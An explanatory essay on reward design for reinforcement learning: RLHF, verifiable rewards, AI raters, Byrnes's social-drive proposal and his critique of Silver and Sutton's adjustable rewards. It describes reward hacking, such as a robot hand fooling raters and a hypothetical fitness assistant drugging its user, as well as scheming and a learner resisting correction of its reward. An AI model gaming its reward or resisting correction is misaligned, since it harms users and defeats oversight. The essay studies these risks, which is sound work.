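To make good use of people's time, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs of clips on which these models disagreed most. Disagreement was a rough measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a learner playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies.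 Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the learner reaches situations nobody has judged, where the reward model may predict far too much reward.

### The backflip and the benchmark tasks

The best-known result of this method is the backflip, which took about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI, a person spent less than an hour making them, while the learner accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The compared clips totaled at most an hour of video, and the reward model scored the rest of the learner's experience.

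OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip. It rewarded the simulated robot for rolling backwards, and gave it more for doing so higher off the ground. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than the one that learned from comparisons. The researchers supplied the backflip comparisons themselves, so this did not test untrained people. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a learner in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars. The Enduro learner had trouble when the background changed.

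For a more systematic test, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the learner. Contractors made most of the comparisons, taking 3 to 5 seconds on each. The researchers also ran versions in which a program made the comparisons using the hidden reward, which let them distinguish the method's limits from those of the human judges.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, a learner trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one that received the true reward. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than the program's. They were much more useful on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the simple hand-written rule for it worked less well. With 1,400 answers from the program,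 the learners did slightly better on average than those with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Enduro the learner did better than a standard algorithm with access to the score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, but people rewarded any progress towards it. In Qbert the learner never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues also list Breakout as a complete failure, although the original paper reports substantial improvement there when the program made the comparisons instead of people.

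Most of the tasks with human feedback were run only once, and on two of the robotics tasks a researcher gave the feedback instead of the contractors. The results are still strong evidence that a person who judges less than 1 percent of a learner's behaviour can direct the rest. But the learner's success depends on whether the person can see what is happening, as OpenAI found when a robot hand fooled its raters by only appearing to grasp an object.

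The method also needs much more experience than TAMER. Warnell and colleagues point out that it trained for around 10 million steps in a simulator, which required powerful hardware, while Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and could run on a laptop. A learner that adds up predicted rewards over time can discover a long sequence of actions that no trainer had in mind, but it has to try a great many sequences first. That many attempts are impractical for a robot in somebody's kitchen but feasible for a language model, because producing another answer takes little compute.

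### From video clips to language models

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from games to chatbots. The method is now commonly known by the same name, usually shortened to RLHF. In 2019, researchers used human preferences to adjust a language model, and later projects applied the same approach to summarising text, answering questions using a web browser, and following instructions. The instruction-following project produced OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

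The standard recipe has three stages:

1. Developers train a language model to respond to instructions by showing it examples of good responses.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

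The reward model is usually a language model too, with an added final layer that turns its reading of a prompt and answer into a single number. If r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the scores of the two answers, the loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the formula for the video clips in another form. Scores of 2 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, as before. The main difference is that the model scores the whole answer at once instead of adding up a number for each moment. When an answer scores badly because of one false sentence, the reward doesn't show which sentence was false.

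*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent. For this reason, a reward model trained on human comparisons scores most of the language model's answers. As the language model improves, developers can collect new comparisons of its answers and update the reward model.

Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release many companies doubted they needed human feedback, and that open research groups often could not afford the data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. Direct Preference Optimization, a cheaper technique introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Human comparisons can still shape the learner, but there is no separate model to score answers that nobody has compared.

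### Human judgments beside AI raters and automatic checks

By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer training process. Lambert says it still dominates the stage for style and hard-to-quantify preferences. But the fastest development has moved to verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible. A program that checks an answer, such as the solution to an equation, gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned reward model is an approximation with gaps that the learner can exploit. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that reward models have done little to improve performance on difficult reasoning problems. Both works accept that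 automatic checks cover only some tasks. For example, no program can confirm that a letter of condolence is tactful.

Developers therefore combine automatically checked rewards with rewards learned from human preferences. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, learned mainly from problems whose answers could be checked automatically. In the last stage of training, according to Lambert, DeepSeek used checkable rewards for reasoning and added reward models for general preferences to refine the model for its users.

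Some developers use a language model instead of people to compare the answers, then use its choices to train a reward model or to adjust the learner directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives the cost of human labels as the main reason. In Constitutional AI, an influential version that Anthropic developed for its Claude models, the rater follows principles written in ordinary language. People then influence the reward by writing the principles, and judge fewer of the answers themselves.

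Another approach gives the AI rater a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticizes the single number from an ordinary reward model as hard to interpret. A rubric makes the reasons for a score visible, but a person or a model has to write down what makes an answer good, which supporters of human reward had hoped to avoid.

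*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese language model, shows that rewards can now come from a mix of sources. The model compares pairs of its own answers against several rubrics, some of which people wrote. According to a summary of the report, its developers first prepared it to judge answers by training it on collections of preference data, then kept refining its judgment during training with problems whose answers can be checked. People still influence the rewards through the rubrics, but no person needs to look at the answers being rewarded.

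Human labels are still needed because an AI rater can be biased or overconfident, and a learner trained on its choices will learn those faults. The statistical survey describes new work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data, so that the result still reflects what people prefer.

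## The case for designing the reward from human drives

A trainer can judge a learner's behaviour without anyone knowing which drives lie behind the judgment. The alternative is to find out which innate drives make people care about one another and write something like them into the reward function. Programmers would again be designing the reward by hand, but they would describe what makes a person kind instead of describing a task. Such a reward could also keep working when no trainer was watching.

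### What a search for good rewards finds

Natural selection gave people their innate drives, and the computer search that Singh and colleagues ran over reward functions imitates that process. Their optimal reward framework defines the best reward function as the one whose learner has the highest fitness on average. In nature, fitness would be something like the number of offspring:

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

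Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the whole life of a learner that learned from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The average is over all the environments the learner might face.

The obvious reward function rewards only what counts towards fitness. Singh and colleagues tested it in a simulated world where a bird looks for worms. The world had nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could not see it from a distance. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

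Each candidate reward had two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. A positive b therefore rewards the bird for doing something it has not done lately.

| Reward function | a | b | Average number of worms eaten |
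|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received a reward only for eating did far worse than one that wandered at random. It planned with a learned model that did not track where the bird had already looked, so the model kept predicting worms where the bird had eaten before. The bird got stuck in most of its simulated lives. The best reward function gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, although novelty adds nothing to fitness by itself.

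Singh and colleagues conclude that innate rewards often make up for a learner's limitations. They quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that someone with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by trying to maximise the number of their descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, so it helps them to want food and sex for their own sake. In another of the experiments, food appeared only in the second half of the learner's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the learner already knew its way to the boxes when they began to contain food.

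The bird lived alone, so the experiment is no evidence about kindness. Engineers also could not easily use the same search to find a reward that produces kindness, because nobody has a program that scores a whole life by how well the learner treated other people, as a program can by counting worms eaten. The search also takes a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions for the experiment with the boxes, on a grid of 36 squares.

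### The learning and steering subsystems

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes basing the reward on human drives, which natural selection has already found. The proposal is for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects using learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Byrnes takes people as the model because if they can bring about a good future, a sufficiently humanlike AI probably can too, and if they can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

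In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning during the person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that the genes specify in advance. For example, a circuit in the mouse brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird of prey, and makes the mouse run.

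The steering subsystem also supplies the reward. Byrnes thinks differences in this reward are the main reason that squirrel and human cortexes learn different behaviors, although they learn in roughly similar ways. In a deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's brainstem rewards high social status.

This division makes kindness hard to explain. The genes can specify a detector for a dark shape, but they can't specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent a particular friend or that friend's job loss. The steering subsystem has no direct access to such concepts. Yet people feel bad when a friend loses a job, so some mechanism must connect these concepts to the steering subsystem.

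Byrnes does not expect an AI to acquire this mechanism by accident. Some sociopaths understand people, language and science well and can carry out elaborate plans, but they seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, so a learner could presumably become very capable without them. Programmers who want results would be more likely to choose a simple reward, such as one for increasing a bank balance. Byrnes thinks this would work until the learner was clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

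The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that feeling other people's emotions as if they were one's own is a natural result of how brains learn to predict reward, and did not have to evolve separately. If so, a learner might develop some empathy without a special drive for it. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains readily learn different feelings about similar things, as people do about tofu and feta.

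An experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college gives Millidge's side some support. Psychologists found that people came to care more about someone if they received rewards when that person was joyful, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. But the participants already had human social drives, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would make a learner without those drives care about anyone.

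### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that could produce both compassion and spite. Later essays divide its output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether a person sees someone as a friend or an enemy, and whether that other person is thinking about them. Suppose that Anna is thinking about Ben:

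| | Ben's mind is on something else | Ben is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna sees Ben as a friend** | Sympathy Reward: Anna feels good if Ben is happy and bad if he suffers | Approval Reward: Anna feels good if Ben thinks well of her and bad if he doesn't |
| **Anna sees Ben as an enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: Anna feels good if Ben suffers | Provocation Reward: Anna feels good about picking a fight with Ben |

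*Social drives 1* (2025) covers Sympathy Reward. If Ben calls to say that his dog has died, Anna feels bad herself, and she is relieved when he sounds more cheerful. She wants to help him partly because his suffering is unpleasant for her. But she can also feel better by changing the subject, deciding that Ben is exaggerating, or avoiding his calls. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they sometimes look away. They may pay attention partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

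That pleasure is an example of Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025). In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when wearing a pair, even if the friends aren't there, because it is pleasant to imagine their reaction. Byrnes guesses that some people think about how others see them 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. Over the years, what their friends and idols admire becomes part of how they see themselves. The people they admire need not be typical of society, since thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

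When a trainer gives reward by pressing a button, the learner gets none until the trainer decides to press it. Approval Reward instead depends on what a person believes someone else feels, or would feel, so an imaginary audience can trigger it.

Byrnes thinks a learner would need both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward because each has bad effects by itself. Sympathy Reward makes a person want others to feel good, whether or not they have asked for help. At its extreme, it would favour slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, and a very powerful AI might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward counters this, because people generally disapprove of anyone who overrides their wishes. But the desire for approval also produces flattery, lying and competition for credit.

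The theory accounts for a wide range of familiar behaviour, but this is weak evidence for a specific brain circuit, since other circuits might explain the same behaviour. In the discussion under "Social drives 2", Byrnes acknowledges that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons supposed to distinguish friends from enemies.

### Why the reward must depend on thoughts

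Most reward functions depend only on what a learner does or what happens in the world. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls them "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and ignored thoughts and feelings. The term covers both game scores and the reward models used for chatbots. A chatbot's reward model has learned from people's judgments, but it still scores only the text the chatbot produces. Byrnes argues that such a reward cannot distinguish honesty from undetected lies.

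*Reward Function Design* (2025) uses the example of a spider to show how a brain can do better. An innate circuit can recognise a large spider in view and send a negative reward, but no innate circuit can directly recognise the belief that a spider is hiding behind the sofa. Because the two situations resemble each other, the value function might at first rate both as bad. If only the visible spider brought a negative reward, however, experience would gradually correct the estimate for the hidden one, and the person would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes.

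Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this with a learned predictor inside the reward system itself. It works in three steps:

1. The innate circuit reacts to spiders that the person can see.
2. The predictor learns which patterns of activity in the brain go along with that reaction.
3. When a mere thought produces a similar pattern, the predictor triggers a real negative reward.

The value function then has a reason to keep treating the hidden spider as bad, because thinking about it really is unpleasant.

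Sympathy could work in the same way. The innate circuit detects another person from faces, voices and touch, and the predictor learns to recognise the thought of a person. Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while someone is there, but continues to react when no one is. If it also learned when no one was there, a person might gradually learn that the feelings of absent friends don't matter.

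Byrnes tests this account with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers to give your spouse a small bubble tea if you let it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody will ever find out. Byrnes would refuse, and presumably most people would too. The choice has no outward consequences for the person making it, but the thought of the aliens' deaths is painful. A learner whose reward depended only on detected behaviour would not have this reason to refuse.

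Rewards that depend on a learner's internal state already exist in a simple form. Byrnes gives curiosity as an example, and the bird's reward for novelty depended on a record of its own past actions. Sympathy would require much more, because programmers would have to find the part of a trained network that represents another person's feelings and connect the reward to it.

### Choosing which drives to copy

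Byrnes warns against copying human drives wholesale. These drives evolved in creatures that have human bodies and grow up at human speed in a human culture, so they might produce different behaviour in an AI. Some, such as bloodlust and a craving for status, are undesirable even in people, and few would want them in a powerful AI.

Byrnes would therefore leave out the two rewards that concern enemies. In the proposed circuit, programmers could do this by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". A learner without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But according to the theory, people feel sympathy partly by briefly simulating another person's emotions, and a learner that lacked one of those emotions might not be able to simulate it. Byrnes suggests that a small amount of spite might therefore be necessary, perhaps only during training.

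The "Notes" also consider which qualities a learner should take pride in. A person might take pride in being a wine connoisseur because friends they admire are connoisseurs, or because they loved wine first and then came to admire others who did. Byrnes prefers the second route for honesty. A learner that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. A learner that started out wanting to please someone it admired might learn only to seem honest. Byrnes acknowledges that the plan is convoluted and that it may appeal to him partly because he shares the first learner's temperament.

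To build Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, programmers would need three things:

1. **Labelled concepts of emotion.** The learner could form these concepts by watching videos of people, and programmers would then look for them inside its network.
2. **Attention to people.** Programmers could use existing software that detects faces and speech, and reward the learner for noticing the people it detects.
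3. **A link from thoughts about people to reward.** Videos might be enough for sympathy. For approval, Byrnes thinks the learner would have to deal with live people, who could give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it.

So the plan still needs people to judge the learner. Programmers could at least choose whose approval the learner wanted.

### What Byrnes concedes

The first difficulty is deciding who deserves sympathy. A learner that didn't recognise people as people might care about them as little as most people care about bacteria, while one that extended sympathy too widely might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People disagree about whether flies and bees deserve sympathy, and can change their minds after reading an essay or seeing what their friends think. Byrnes leans towards a learner that cares directly about people and treats animals well to the extent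 that people want it to. Others would object that this gives animals too little protection. The programmers would have to decide, because the theory cannot settle the question.

A second difficulty is that norms may depend on a rough balance of power. In Byrnes's argument between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist thinks that people behave well partly because someone might find out. Even Byrnes, who is unusually scrupulous about honesty, reports imagining getting caught and feeling ashamed when tempted to lie. A vastly more capable AI might think of lies that nobody could detect. If it wanted admiration, it could also alter people's brains until they adored it.

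The optimist answers that pride does not require a real audience. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't gain anything by manipulating a cartoon character. Byrnes also notices that he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but feels hardly any discomfort about annoying someone with a view he is confident is right. This looks more like pride in being honest than fear of punishment.

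Byrnes concludes that good behaviour can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the drives are set up correctly. The human evidence for this is thin. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, but his power was far from absolute. "Social drives 2" also gives some support to the pessimist's view, observing that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers because Approval Reward makes flattery pleasant and they can choose their company.

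The most serious difficulty is that nobody has written a reward function that works. Even if programmers knew which drives to include, they would not know how strong to make each one. Too much Sympathy Reward could overwhelm the respect for people's wishes, and too little would have no effect. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes expresses "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", though he has no proof that it can't. The "Notes" state more bluntly, "I have no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all."

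Byrnes therefore wants researchers to start a field of reward function design. Its main question would be which rewards, if any, produce a capable learner that does not ruthlessly pursue power. Researchers would study the brain's drives and also look for rewards that no animal has. Byrnes plans to begin with human personality, on the theory that people differ partly because their innate drives differ in strength. If that is right, differences between honest people and flatterers could provide clues about which reward settings to use.

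### Judgment now or theory later

Supporters of human reward can reply that trainers can use their own judgment now, before this theory is worked out. Nine trainers taught a program to play Tetris without a theory of the brain circuits behind human drives, and language model developers have used human comparisons for years. A trainer can also apply an ordinary sense of right and wrong without knowing how it works. A complete account of human kindness could take decades and might turn out to be wrong.

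This argument is strong for today's systems but weaker for the future systems that concern Byrnes, because success at Tetris or polite conversation doesn't show that a much more capable learner would acquire the trainer's values. Byrnes also doubts that people could judge such a learner quickly and often enough. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in roughly 5 to 25 years, with great uncertainty in both directions. Developers could build this AI without understanding compassion, so they may not start work on the problem until the system is running.

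Researchers could pursue both human reward and a reward designed from human drives, since the designed reward would also depend on people's reactions. When a trainer says "great!", a learner like the one Christiano and colleagues built treats the judgment as evidence of which behaviour should score highly. In Byrnes's design, the same word would matter because the learner already had a drive to be well thought of, and that drive would have to keep working after the trainer left. Researchers can test human reward without such a drive, but they can't test Byrnes's proposal until someone works out how to build one.

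## The case for taking reward from the world and letting people adjust it

Measurements of the world can supply a reward without any theory of human drives. A fitness tracker already records its wearer's heart rate, and a language school marks exams. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose taking most of a learner's reward from measurements like these and letting the people it works for adjust how much each one counts.

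### Judging an action or measuring its result

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. People who rate chatbot answers often work this way. For example, they may compare two pieces of health advice that nobody has followed. A "grounded" reward instead measures what happens after the action. A health assistant's reward could come from the user's resting heart rate, a language tutor's from exam results, and a materials designer's from a test of tensile strength.

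People can also supply grounded rewards when they report a result, such as how a cake tasted, instead of prejudging it from the recipe. The trainers who approved of a Tetris placement before the next piece fell were prejudging in this sense, but the people who compared backflip clips had at least seen the robot move.

The main argument for measuring results is that judging actions before seeing their results limits what a learner can achieve. If raters don't recognise a better strategy, the learner gets no reward for finding it. Silver and Sutton imagine a learner trained on the reasoning of past experts. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of God if the experts lived 1,000 years ago, or in terms of Newton's mechanics if they lived 300 years ago. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing predictions against the world, and Silver and Sutton want learners to do the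 same.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But the checker tests directly whether a proof is valid, and no tracker measures a person's health that directly.

### How the two levels work

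Silver and Sutton accept that a single measurement can't make a learner do whatever its user wants. A learner rewarded only for profit would be a poor language tutor. Their solution is a reward function that changes with the user's goal and feedback:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. The reward function selects relevant measurements and combines them into one number.
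3. The learner acts by itself and trains to increase that number over time.
4. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are.
5. The system adjusts the reward function to increase satisfaction, and the learner continues with the new reward.

They suggest that the reward function could be a neural network that takes in the learner's dealings with both the user and the world. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

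r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measurement and each w is the weight it receives. At the lower level, the weights stay fixed while the learner looks for the policy that brings the most reward. At the upper level, the system looks for better weights:

w* = the w that maximises S(π_w)

Here π_w is the policy the learner arrives at under weights w, and S is the user's satisfaction with the results. Singh and colleagues' search for good reward functions had the same structure, with evolutionary fitness in place of satisfaction.

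A hypothetical fitness assistant can recommend a hard plan or a moderate one. It measures how far the user's resting heart rate is below 70 beats a minute, how many hours they sleep, and how many thousands of steps they take each day.

| Daily measurement | Hard plan | Moderate plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beats below 70 | 8 | 6 |
| Hours of sleep | 6 | 8 |
| Thousands of steps | 18 | 10 |

The weights start at 0.3 for heart rate, 0.3 for sleep and 0.4 for steps. The hard plan then earns 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 18, or 11.4 a day, so the assistant recommends it. After a month the user complains of exhaustion, and the system moves some weight from steps to sleep.

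| Month | Weights (heart rate, sleep, steps) | Reward for hard plan | Reward for moderate plan | User's satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.65, 0.05 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 8 |

The first change is in the right direction, but the hard plan still earns more reward, so the user's days and satisfaction stay the same. Only the second change alters the recommendation. Over the three months, the user gives three ratings, which guide about 90 daily rewards. Silver and Sutton have this ratio in mind when they argue that a small amount of human data can support a large amount of autonomous learning.

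The example also shows how little information a rating carries. A score of 3 doesn't show which weight is wrong, so the system faces the credit assignment problem again, this time for the weights in the reward function. A complaint in words gives the system more information, which is a reason to let the reward function take in conversations with the user. If the user is unhappy because the training leaves no time for friends, the system would have to add a fourth measurement, because no weighting of these three will capture that.

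### Correcting the reward before disaster

Silver and Sutton think an adjustable reward could also be safer than a fixed one. Their example is a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns all of the Earth's resources into them. With their method, signs of human concern would change the reward function before production got that far. Silver made the same argument on a DeepMind podcast, which *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes. There, he gives the system the overall goal of supporting human well-being, and it would switch to a different combination of measurements once the paperclips started to distress people.

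Silver and Sutton compare letting people adjust the reward to how people manage one another. A manager who sets a sales target will revise it if staff start to game it. A fixed reward, like the score in CoastRunners, can't be revised this way. They also expect the physical world to slow AI progress, since even a drug designed with AI still has to go through trials, which take time.

Their paper says "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", and Silver said on the podcast that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research. They also concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when a learner acts by itself for months, and may find it harder to interpret a learner that abandons human ways of thinking.

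The argument works best for harm that people notice early and can still undo. Neighbours would see paperclip factories spreading and object, but a medicine whose side effects appear after ten years would cause no distress until millions of people had taken it.

### When every available reward is dangerous

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but expects their plan for its motives to fail. Byrnes pictures the upper level as a small learning system that has two buttons, "good" and "bad", and sets the weights on 100 measurements. Byrnes calls the possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and if every one of them makes the learner dangerous, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses.

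The fitness assistant shows what this means. With the weights from the third month, the moderate plan earns 7.5 a day. A learner with enough power over the user's life could earn more from any one of the three measurements:

| Action | Measurement | Daily reward from that measurement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the tracker to a paint shaker | 200,000 steps | 0.05 × 200 = 10 |
| Drug the user | 20 hours of sleep | 0.65 × 20 = 13 |
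| Let the user's heart stop | 70 beats below 70 | 0.3 × 70 = 21 |

The paint shaker and the drugs are Byrnes's examples, and the last row follows from the formula. The system could remove the first problem, but not the other two, by setting the weight on steps to 0. To remove all three, it would have to set every weight to 0, which would leave the learner with no reward.

Programmers could cap the measurements, for example by giving no credit for more than 9 hours of sleep. Byrnes expects a capable learner to find another loophole, such as forcing the user to exercise right up to the cap. A longer-term goal allows more drastic plans. A learner told to help someone learn Spanish over five years might steal money for tutors and research, or bribe whoever runs the exam.

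No fitness app can do this today, and Byrnes accepts that developers can currently fix a bad reward by switching the learner off, editing the reward and trying again. The upper level in Silver and Sutton's proposal automates part of this process. Byrnes thinks it will stop working once learners plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. In the first month, the hard plan earned a daily reward of 11.4 and the moderate plan 8.2. A learner that foresaw the complaint could calculate that switching plans would lower its daily reward by 3.2 under its current weights, and might act to keep those weights.

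Silver and Sutton mention that their system can also be viewed as one in which human feedback is the learner's only real reward and the measurements are just a means to it. The learner would then have less reason to protect old weights, but Byrnes replies that the learner could force people to give good feedback.

Showing that every available reward is dangerous is harder than giving alarming examples. Leike and colleagues proved that some reward function would make acceptable behaviour optimal, and Byrnes also thinks a suitable one probably exists. The disagreement is over whether any mixture of heart rates, profits and satisfaction ratings comes close to it. Byrnes has no proof that covers every mixture, but he challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a specific reward function so that he can explain how a learner would game it. Their proposal doesn't contain one, so they have not yet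 met that challenge, and the burden is reasonably on them.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued, more hopefully, that companies would have to solve the problem of learners gaming their reward before they could build anything very powerful, because such learners also produce research papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes tests but doesn't work. Byrnes answered that a company could make a learner useful without making it care about anyone, by withholding the reward until it had checked the result, for example until a billion dollars had reached the company's bank account.

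Another option is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, which leaves less time for elaborate schemes. But Silver and Sutton want learners that can accept a loss now for a gain months later. Byrnes notes that some of Silver's DeepMind colleagues, who developed a safety technique called MONA, see effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger. Silver and Sutton count such strategies among the main benefits of their approach.

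Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In an earlier talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton had questioned treating future AIs as a threat when "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes objects that Sutton reasons in detail about such AIs in his own paper, and that people can reason about their motives in the same way.

### Attempts since 2025

Both researchers have since started companies. Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first round of investment ever, and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, describes the company's goal as building systems that learn beyond the limits of human knowledge.

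Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they focus on how a learner can keep learning without losing what it already knows. Javed wants people to be able to teach their own copy of a model without competing with 100,000 other users. A reward that each user adjusts would suit that goal, but the interview does not cover how to choose the reward. Hu Hanyan (2026), in a Chinese news report on a talk by Sutton, says that Sutton's planned design would let the learner set its own subproblems, and that Sutton doesn't think anyone can build it yet.

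Other researchers have built parts of the two-level system. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods in which an upper level adjusts extra rewards to improve performance on the real task. One method from 2020 learned how much weight to give rewards that people had suggested. It could ignore harmful suggestions and even benefit from some unhelpful ones. This is encouraging for Silver and Sutton, but the upper level in these methods can check its adjustments against the task's true reward. A fitness assistant can check only against the user's satisfaction, so it would learn to ignore a harmful measurement only if the harm made the user less satisfied.

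*EAU* (2026) describes a training system for AI agents that work with users over many turns. The system adds intermediate rewards when an agent rarely succeeds, and revises hand-designed rewards that lead to unwanted behaviour. It also records which reward designs helped, to guide later changes. This comes close to the correction Silver and Sutton want, although it happens during training on defined tasks.

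The nearest match to the weighted sum comes from recommendation systems. *GRADE* (Hong, Wang and Ren, 2025) describes a method for the Chinese video company Kuaishou that learns separate weights for each user, replacing weights that engineers tuned by hand. The method compares groups of candidate weights and scores them on a mixture of user feedback, predictions from other models, and fixed rules, because user feedback alone is too sparse to guide the search. The weights only balance the objectives of a recommendation or search system, which can do far less harm than an agent pursuing a goal for months.

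Any such system also needs a measure of satisfaction for its upper level. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that users can add to a chatbot's reply. The developers chose hearts because they are clearly positive, common enough to train on, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users return. They admit that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes", which they check later. But a user can give a heart to a diet plan before trying it, which Silver and Sutton would call prejudgement.

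## The case for treating human feedback as information

A user who adds a heart to a chatbot's reply may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that the conversation is over. A learner trained to earn hearts doesn't have to work out which. Some psychologists and computer scientists think training it this way is a mistake. They regard praise and blame as messages, and want the learner to work out what the person meant instead of collecting as much praise as it can.

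Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, describe a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for such sentences at first, but he comes to find writing them satisfying and so continues after his mentor stops reading his work. If he had wanted only the praise, he would have stopped, just as an animal stops walking down a path that no longer leads to honey. Allen took the praise as evidence that clear writing was worth doing.

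The same paper argues that this distinction explains some disappointing research. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to explain how children learn social behaviour with the conditioning principles that worked on laboratory animals, but most eventually turned to other theories. When computer scientists let people train reward-maximising programs, the programs often unlearned what they had been taught or developed unwanted behaviour. These failures could have other causes, so it helps to look at what people do when they teach.

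### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

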